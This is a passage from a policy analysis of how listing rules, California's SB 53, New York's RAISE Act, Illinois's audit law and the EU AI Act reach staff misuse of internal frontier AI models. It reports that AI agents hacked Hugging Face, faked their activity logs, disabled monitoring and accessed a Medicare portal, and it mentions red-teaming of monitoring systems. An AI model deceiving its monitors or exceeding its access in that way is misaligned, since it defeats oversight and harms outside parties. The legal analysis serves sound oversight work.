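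Listing makes false statements riskier for a company. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and can claim damages for the fall in the share price. This also applies to what a company says about safety, if investors would think it important. If a listed developer announced that it recorded and reviewed all staff use of its strongest models but in fact exempted its executives, the announcement could create liability under securities law. The directors would have a financial reason to ask for a list of exemptions before approving the announcement.

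The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit against the public interest. They used to need 2 percent of Anthropic's shares, which would cost about $22 billion at the offering price. They now need $2 million worth, or roughly 24,000 shares. Many funds qualify, but they would still have to learn that something had gone wrong.

The audit committee may be more useful than any of these suits, provided its members want to look. They can hire an expert to examine the log at the company's expense, and the chief executive cannot veto the choice.

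### Founders, trust and a "controlled company"

Ordinary shareholders cannot replace Anthropic's directors if the directors fail to check how staff use its models. The company designed its five classes of shares to separate financial ownership from voting power.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | General matters, one vote per share |
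| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General matters, with a fixed 50.1 percent of the vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders' share has no economic value but carries a majority of the votes on anything put to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders deadlock, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The same article reports that the first draft of the registration document had no founders' share and left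 control with the trust.

The arrangement has no expiry date. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, it ends only if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, after which a 450-day transition begins. Five of the seven founders would therefore have to leave, and the others would keep their power for about another year and a half. If four left, any two of the remaining three could direct the majority vote of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

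The trust is supposed to be the outside check. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and, since October, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but they can choose four directors who can, and remove directors who refuse to act.

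Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", its term for a company in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), attributes this status to the trust's power, while The Legal 500 attributes it to the founders' share. In either case, a controlled company need not have a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for executive pay and for nominating directors. It still needs an independent audit committee, and the certifications and section 404 apply in full.

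Anthropic says it will use the exemption only for its nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. The choice probably matters most for the three board seats that the trust does not fill. At the time of the filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, neither of whom is an Anthropic executive.

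If the chief executive in the test case ran a company with this structure, he would have less control over the people investigating him than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. He would hold one of the seven founders' votes and have no vote in choosing the four trust directors, who could demand the log and dismiss him by four votes to three. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* draws a similar contrast with SpaceX, whose offering concentrated power in Elon Musk.

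The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is less impressed. He concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, that they and the employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The power to overrule matters because a check is weaker than its voting powers suggest if the people it restrains can remove it. But the founders would have to act together, with the employees' support and probably in public, which is much harder than making a private request to an administrator.

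The more basic problem is that trustees and directors do not read logs. A structure like this protects people who act on a finding, but it helps only after someone has given them one.

### What Anthropic tells investors about insiders

Anthropic devoted more than 90 pages of its registration document to risks, including insiders. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns that people with access to its systems could obtain its confidential information without authorisation. It says someone might take a job there under a false identity, and outsiders might pressure employees into sharing sensitive data.

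These are serious risks, but in each example the company is the victim and its property is at stake. An executive who used the company's model against somebody else would harm people who own no shares.

Companies write risk warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings list what could happen and seldom reveal what has. But in 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described misuse of users' data to investors as merely possible when it already knew that a developer had misused the data. A listed AI company could face the same charge if it described insider misuse of its models as a possibility after its own security team had confirmed a serious case. The charge would not apply if nobody had checked the usage logs, because the company would not have known about the misuse.

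### What binds private companies as well

OpenAI has none of the duties that come with a listing, but other laws still apply to it. Delaware directors have the same duty of oversight at private companies as at listed ones, and the FTC can act against deceptive claims by either. The new state laws on frontier AI apply to developers based on their size and computing power, whether or not they are listed. Securities fraud is also illegal in private sales of shares. In 2018 the SEC charged the blood-testing company Theranos, which never listed, with deceiving investors who had put in more than $700 million.

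The part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that bears most directly on usage records applies to everyone, including private companies. Anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to twenty years, even if the investigation has not yet begun. If the chief executive in the test case told the administrator to delete his sessions because he expected a federal investigation, both men could be guilty. But the law applies only when someone intends to obstruct an investigation, and it does not require a company to create a log or to keep one for any particular time. If the company routinely deleted every session after 30 days, the first twelve days of sessions would be gone by the end of the six weeks, probably without anyone breaking this law.

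## California's SB 53: reporting internal use and incidents to the state

California's SB 53 applies to frontier AI developers whether or not they are publicly traded. It requires the largest to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, a subject that the rules on accounts, data security and directors' duties do not mention. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Companies have to report a particular event only if it meets a strict definition.

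### Which companies the law covers

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The count includes later fine-tuning, so a helpful-only version of a frontier model is also a frontier model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was far above that threshold.

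All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries about internal use to the state, and only they face the law's penalties.

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it begins training, so it cannot avoid the law by keeping a model to itself. But it has to publish a transparency report on a model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A model that only staff use therefore never requires this report. The definition at least makes clear that internal use is not deployment, which the White House Accord left unclear.

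### What the published framework must cover

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it handles catastrophic risk. Of the ten subjects the framework must address, four bear directly on staff:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally";
- how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties";
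- which internal governance practices ensure that it follows the framework;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms for overseeing it.

The phrase "internal parties" makes no exception for executives, but the provision only protects the weights from being altered or taken, and the chief executive in the hypothetical test case only sends prompts. The duty to describe internal governance could cover his sessions if a company chose to explain who reviews its logs, but the company could also satisfy that duty with a paragraph about its safety committee.

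The legislature set no minimum for any of these subjects. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A large developer still breaks the law if it breaks the promises in its framework, which, as in Uber's case, gives its lawyers a reason to promise little. An earlier draft would have required an independent auditor to check compliance every year from 2030 and send a summary to the attorney general, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

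Developers may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require them to create or keep a log of what staff do with their models.

### The summaries of internal risk

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the office in writing. Cal OES normally coordinates the state's response to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the state's cybersecurity centre hosts the online portal for these filings, which also accepts incident reports from developers and the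 public.

The company must summarise "any" assessments it has made, but the law does not fix how many it should make, which leaves the company a good deal of control. Its framework has to explain how it assesses risk from internal use, so a company that never made an assessment would probably be breaking its own framework. The law also doesn't prescribe what a summary must contain. One developer could comply by reporting how many staff can use its unrestricted model, how many alerts their sessions raised and what investigators found, and another by sending a page concluding that the risk is low.

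The assessments also need to cover only catastrophic risk, which the statute defines in two parts. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. It must also come about by one of three routes:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
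- the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

An employee's use of a helpful-only model to design a pathogen would fall under the weapons part of the definition, so a company that took its assessment seriously would have to consider which staff can put such questions to the model. Most other misuse by people falls outside the definition, because the model has to be acting without meaningful human oversight for it to count. The more closely a person directs the misuse, the less likely it is to meet that condition. The definition lists extortion, and the chief executive in the test case comes close to it if he plans to use officials' debts against them. But he reads the model's answers and decides what to do next, which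 is meaningful human oversight in the ordinary sense.

### Critical safety incidents and the two deadlines

Developers have to report four kinds of event, which the statute calls critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
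- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

The developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use. The report need not identify the account involved or its user, or describe what the log contains.

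Both deadlines start when the company discovers an incident, so they may never start for a company that records its staff's sessions but doesn't read them.

### Misuse by staff that nobody has to report

Deception by a model is the only one of the four kinds of incident that can occur without injury or property loss. Five hypothetical events show how this applies to staff.

| Event at a frontier developer | Must the company report it? | Reason |
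|---|---|---|
| The chief executive uses an unrestricted model to plan how to pressure officials | No | The plan involves none of the listed harms |
| An engineer copies unreleased weights and sells them | Only if somebody dies or is injured as a result | Theft of weights is not enough |
| An employee gets a model's help with a pathogen, and the security team stops him in time | No | The risk has not materialised |
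| An employee orders an agent to attack a hospital's network, and one patient dies | Probably not | The agent obeyed a person, and one death is far below the threshold for catastrophe |
| An agent secretly disables its monitoring during routine work | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Deception by a model does not need a victim |

The statute does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the hospital attack counts. A prosecutor could argue that a company has lost control of a model when an employee turns it against a hospital. But the phrase more naturally means that the model itself has stopped obeying people, which is also its usual meaning in AI safety.

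The question would be harder if an executive told an agent to hide his sessions from the security team, because the model would then be deceiving its developer on orders from the company's own leadership. Even then, the company would have to report it only if the concealment increased the risk of a catastrophe. In the test case, the administrator can delete the entries himself without using a model.

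There are good reasons for a high reporting threshold. If AI companies had to report every stolen password, the state office receiving the reports would soon stop reading them carefully, as analysts do after too many false alerts. Other laws already punish the bullying of a few officials, so a law on catastrophes is an odd place to address it. But those other laws work only if someone discovers the bullying, and SB 53 does not help with that.

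### What the state can do with the reports

Cal OES must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. It must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. California's public records law does not apply to the summaries or the incident reports, so journalists cannot request them. This protects security measures from people who want to evade them, but it also prevents the public from judging the summaries' quality.

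The statute lets Cal OES and the attorney general share incident reports and reports from employees with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It protects those employees from retaliation in some cases. The list of documents that may be shared does not include the internal-use summaries. The statute also does not let Cal OES demand the records behind a summary, inspect a company's systems or interview its staff. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

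Officials could still compare one quarter's summary with the next and ask why a section on staff access had disappeared, or compare companies' summaries and ask why only one mentions insiders. A company could refuse to answer, but it would risk a penalty if it lied. For example, if it told the state that it logged all use of its strongest models when it actually exempted its executives, that could be a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A chief executive who had ordered the exemption could hardly claim good faith for himself, though the law penalises the company and not him.

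The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, according to the full text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 12 minutes. A large developer would probably worry more about the bad publicity from being sued than about the money.

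### The first year

The first serious test of the law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

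No death or injury followed the attack, and nobody has suggested that it caused $1 billion in damage, so three of the four kinds of incident plainly did not apply. The fourth, deception by a model, is a closer call. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like a deceptive technique used against monitoring. The exemption for evaluations covers only those designed to bring out deception, and this one tested hacking skills. OpenAI could still have argued that the behaviour did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, a phrase that leaves plenty of room for judgment. If about 700 agents can attack another company and falsify their logs without meeting the threshold, one employee's misuse is very unlikely to do so.

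Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. Outsiders cannot check, because they cannot see the filings. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The statute does not require it to report how many internal-use summaries it has received, so the public may not learn whether every developer filed them.

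California's main action against a frontier developer in 2026 used older laws. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million. Bonta is instead seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which suggests he thought SB 53 did not cover the conduct or that a violation would be harder to prove. He is also asking for a court order to change the company's practices, which may matter more to him than the fines.

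The suit suggests that a company's records can contain much that its public statements leave out. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents in tests more than 80 times, though it had made only 27 such cases public (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Bonta's office had sent the company an investigative subpoena on 30 September. He accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations (CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026)). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and engaged constructively with his office, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has yet tested either side's account.

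One allegation comes close to the category of deception by a model. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is not public whether OpenAI also reported this to Cal OES or thought it had to.

### The Medicare portal and the reporting clock

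Another OpenAI incident that summer offers a rough comparison between the statutory deadlines and how quickly a company actually reports. One of OpenAI's agents reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, on 18 June 2026. The company knew about it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

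If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have met it only if it discovered the incident on or after 26 August. If it knew on 1 August, it took 40 days to report the incident. Discovery on any day in August would also have put it past the 24-hour deadline, though that deadline applies only when there is an imminent danger to life or health.

Neither deadline applied, because access to a portal is not a critical safety incident unless it leads to one of the listed harms or involves serious deception of the developer. SB 53 also requires reports to California, and the body that needed to know was federal. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) points out.

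The case involved an agent, so it is weak evidence of how fast a company would report an employee. The company might act faster against somebody it could dismiss, or slower against somebody senior. Most of the delay probably came before the company knew. At least 44 days passed between the access and the beginning of August, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that period. The chief executive's sessions in the test case last 42 days, so a company that took 44 days to notice them would find out after he had finished.

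### Proposals for disclosing more about internal use

SB 53 leaves the contents of the summaries open. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers answer questions in four areas: what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and how the company governs their use. The proposal also covers publicly available models if the company relies on them for privileged work such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining its core systems. That is sensible, because releasing a model to the public does not remove the risks of using it inside the company.

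Several of their questions come close to a review of staff access. They would ask a developer how many employees can use the internal models and how senior they are, which uses it prohibits, whether it logs interactions, and how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards. They would also ask what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether models work unsupervised for minutes, hours or days. Developers would publish short summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. The researchers concede that a developer could still be embarrassed if a regulator found a practice it disliked, but they argue that companies benefit from finding such problems early.

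They cite the work of David Rein of METR as evidence that outsiders can help. Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A written description of those systems would probably not have revealed the flaws, which is a reason to let outsiders test the monitoring as well as read about it.

Maheshwari and colleagues suggest a single report format that would satisfy California's law, New York's law and the European Union's code of practice. Whenever companies start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, they would write a new risk report arguing that this use is safe. Officials would then get information sooner than under a quarterly schedule, which can leave a new model in use for almost three months before the state hears about it.

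California's officials have concentrated on incidents and audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for auditors' registration and independence but do not require developers to hire them (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Nine days later he ordered state agencies to recommend stronger measures. Their nonbinding report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Its main proposals would change much of SB 53.

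| Subject | SB 53 now | Proposal of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Incidents to report | Four narrow kinds | A wider range |
| Independent checks | None required | Licensed verifiers throughout training, development and deployment |
| What verifiers tell the state | Nothing | Unredacted findings |
| Use of AI to develop AI | No specific disclosure | The amount of computing power used for it |
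| Emergency power | None | The state can order a model shut down |

The experts also suggest that the state might assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). A state-assigned evaluator would be freer to ask about a chief executive's account. From 7 December, legislators could introduce bills based on the report.

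If a 48-hour deadline had covered such incidents, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare access by 2 September. But the wider range of incidents seems to cover mainly models that escape control, since Newsom had asked the agencies to include cases like the Hugging Face attack in the definition. In the test case the model does exactly as the chief executive asks, so his six weeks would probably still not have to be reported. A state power to shut down a dangerous model would not help against him either, because the model is not the source of the danger.

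Charnock and colleagues' question about the number and seniority of staff with access would be more useful. Suppose the state required an answer every quarter for each unrestricted model. If an executive had access, the company would have to disclose it, omit him and risk a penalty for a misleading statement, or withdraw his access before the filing. The answer would not reveal what he had asked the model. A quarterly count could also miss six weeks of access between two filings, unless the state asked the company to include everyone who had access at any time since the last report.

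## Audit and incident-reporting rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union

Officials in California cannot demand the records behind a developer's summary of its internal risks. New York and Illinois have copied most of California's SB 53, but New York has added a dedicated office and Illinois has added a yearly audit. The European Union relies more on its own officials. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to ask developers for documents and fine those that refuse.

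### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in New York, and its thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's.

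A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the act within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Registration opened in November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January. They must give their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the office can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day. Kwon and Casper point out that California has no such register, but that New York's identifies developers without identifying the models they run internally.

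Large developers must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the office currently wants these within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If the six weeks in the hypothetical test case ran from 4 January to 14 February 2027, the summary for that quarter would be due by 30 April, 75 days after the chief executive had finished, and would not have to mention him.

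DIGIT has slightly more power over the summaries than California's office does. A developer that wants a different schedule needs DIGIT's agreement, whereas developers in California can set their own. DIGIT can also pass the summaries to other government bodies, including the state's attorney general.

The office can also write regulations, and may consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to ask every developer how many people had access to an unrestricted model during the quarter, and how senior they were. The answers would be more useful than a general summary, though still self-reported.

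### What New York counts as an incident

The amended act uses California's term, "critical safety incident", for the same four kinds of event, so it does not cover the chief executive's sessions either.

The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if the use gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. An employee who got a model's help with a pathogen might have met that test even if the security team had stopped him in time. The chief executive probably would not have, because an administrator had given him access and his plans threatened nobody's life. The amendment removed unauthorized use, the only category directly about people misusing a model.

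Developers must report an incident to DIGIT within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the company decides that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. A company can't postpone the deadline by keeping its investigation open, but it can send corrections later. Incidents that pose an imminent danger must be reported within 24 hours, as in California.

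### Who checks in New York

DIGIT must review the incident reports that developers send. The act does not require an audit or give the office an express right to inspect a company's systems or logs. A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that in September 2026 Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, and promised more within months.

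Only New York's attorney general can sue for the RAISE Act's main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The 2025 bill had allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. On 17 November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws. A much older state law also lets her office subpoena records when it investigates persistent fraud or illegality in a business. This is probably the state's best way to get a usage log, but the office must first suspect wrongdoing.

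### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law has the same definitions, incident categories and 72-hour deadline as New York's. Companies report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that parts of the law take effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

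| Subject | Rule in SB 315 |
|---|---|
| Who must hire an auditor | Every large frontier developer, every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies |
| Who may audit | A third party with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety; neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| What the auditor may see | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents |
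| What the company may insist on | Confidentiality, reading on its premises, and limits on taking notes or copies |
| What the report must contain | Whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, a detailed assessment of internal controls, the methods used and any conflicts of interest |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days after the company receives it |

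The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

The audit's findings about staff depend on what the company has promised. If its framework states that it logs all use of unrestricted models and reviews the list of users every month, the auditor has to check whether it does. The log and the list would be "reasonably necessary" materials. In the test case, the auditor might find that someone was given access with no recorded reason and that an administrator could delete log entries. If the framework only promises to protect the weights from theft, the auditor could examine the company properly without ever asking who had been using the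 model.

The requirement to assess internal controls may help in the second case. It covers how the company has chosen and empowered the senior people responsible for those controls, so an auditor could reasonably ask whether the head of security can refuse the chief executive. But the law does not require a company to keep its log until the auditor arrives, so if the company deletes sessions after 30 days, an auditor who comes in October will find no sessions from the winter.

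### Publication and redaction in Illinois

The company may redact parts of the report only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The copy sent to the state is also redacted, and officials who ask for the report receive it "with redactions", so they cannot check the company's choices against the full text. The company keeps the unredacted copy.

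This is weaker than the FTC's order against Uber, which requires the assessor's full report to go to the regulator. The Illinois auditor also has no express duty to warn the state about a serious finding. A company that breaks its own framework can face the same penalties as in New York, so the auditor's description of a material deviation could become evidence against it. That gives the audit some force, but it also gives the company a reason to argue that a deviation is immaterial.

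The independence rule forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but does not clearly forbid an auditor from selling the company other services. Illinois requires only that the report disclose conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them.

### California's rules for auditors

Illinois requires developers to hire a competent auditor but does not keep a list of firms that qualify. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire one.

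A firm that met California's requirements could cite this in Illinois as evidence of its competence, and a developer choosing an auditor for 2028 could start with firms on California's register. But registration would not by itself show that a firm satisfies the Illinois law, which requires expertise in frontier models in particular, and it would not specify what the firm should test.

### Whether the EU's AI Act reaches internal models

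The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models once their makers place them on the EU market. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The EU AI Act can apply to a model that only a company's own staff use, even if the company never releases it. Kwon and Casper explain that the act treats a company as putting an AI system into service when it supplies the system "for own use". Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the act, adds that a model inside such a system should count as placed on the market. Since staff normally use a model through a system with tools and an interface, most internal models would be covered if companies use them in the EU.

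The same recital also says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and the rights of natural persons are not affected. A model that writes the code of a commercial chatbot is arguably essential to a service. The chief executive's use in the test case is unrelated to any service, but compiling files on officials' debts and families affects those officials' rights, so the exception should not cover it.

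The act would probably not apply if all the sessions took place in San Francisco on a model with no European users. It is more likely to apply if the unrestricted model is a version of one already on sale in Europe, because the duties apply throughout a model's life. No court has decided how far those duties extend to an internal version. A developer could contest the point, because recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding by themselves.

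### The Code of Practice and insiders

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote for the Commission, is voluntary and sets out how a company can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Developers that do not sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do.

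Signatories have to set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they intend to resist, including insiders. The suggested measures include:

- background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased model weights;
- training staff to recognise and report insider threats;
- confining models so that they cannot copy themselves out;
- checking training data for signs of tampering;
- reviewing at least every six months who may access the weights.

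These measures protect the model from the company's staff, but do much less to protect other people from staff who use it. The chief executive in the test case never touches the weights, and a background check on him would have found nothing.

The code is stronger on reporting lines. It asks signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, advising on and monitoring it, and providing independent assurance that the process works. The people responsible for assurance, such as a head of internal audit, report to the board in its supervisory role or to another independent body, and are supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent. External assurance is needed only "as appropriate". This structure is close to the one in the White House Accord, but signatories to the code use it to help show that they comply with a binding law.

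Signatories can define their own risk tiers, which Kwon and Casper say could let a company describe its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there. They add that for a model used only internally, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework. The detailed report on a model is due when that model goes on the market.

### Serious incidents in the EU and the American states

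The AI Act defines a serious incident much more broadly than the state laws do. Its definition includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The code adds deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Event | New York and Illinois | EU, under the code |
|---|---|---|
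| An engineer copies unreleased weights and sells them | Reportable only if somebody dies or is injured as a result | Reportable within 5 days as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| An employee orders an agent to attack a hospital's network, and one patient dies | Probably not reportable | Reportable within 10 days, or 2 if the attack irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
| An agent secretly disables its monitoring | Reportable if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable unless harm or a serious breach follows |
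| The chief executive plans how to pressure officials | Not reportable | Reportable within 15 days if the plans break a law protecting fundamental rights |

The last row would depend on the facts. If the officials were in the EU, secretly compiling files on their private lives could break data protection law, and the company might then have to report its own chief executive. This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to an incident rule for the test case, but it still relies on somebody reading the log, recognising a legal breach and being willing to report it to EU regulators.

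### What the Commission can demand

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can require a developer to hand over the documents the act makes it keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model's interface or source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

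The maximum EU fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether a company breaks its main duties, ignores a request or gives a misleading answer. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion would be about $138 million. Based on its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone, the maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1 billion. The maximum for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million.

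The Commission could use its information-request power to obtain usage records, provided that they bear on a duty in the act. The most obvious such duty is security. Officials could ask who had access to an unrestricted model over the past six months, who approved that access and what the log contains, because they could not otherwise judge whether the company controls insider access. They would have more trouble justifying a request for every prompt an executive had typed.

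Officials must still think to ask, and Kwon and Casper warn that such powers can go unused when a model is internal, since nothing outside the company alerts officials to it. The Commission could partly avoid this by sending every large developer the same questions about staff access once a year. The act does not require it to announce its requests, so the public may not learn that it has asked or what a company answered.

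### Records or the company's account of them

The three regimes differ most in whether anyone in authority could see the log itself.

| | What the authority receives without asking | Whether it could obtain the usage log |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Registration, quarterly summaries and incident reports | Not under the RAISE Act, though the attorney general could subpoena it in an investigation |
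| Illinois | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Not under SB 315; an auditor could see it if the audit required it |
| EU | The safety framework, incident reports, and reports on models placed on the market | Yes, if the Commission needed it to assess compliance |

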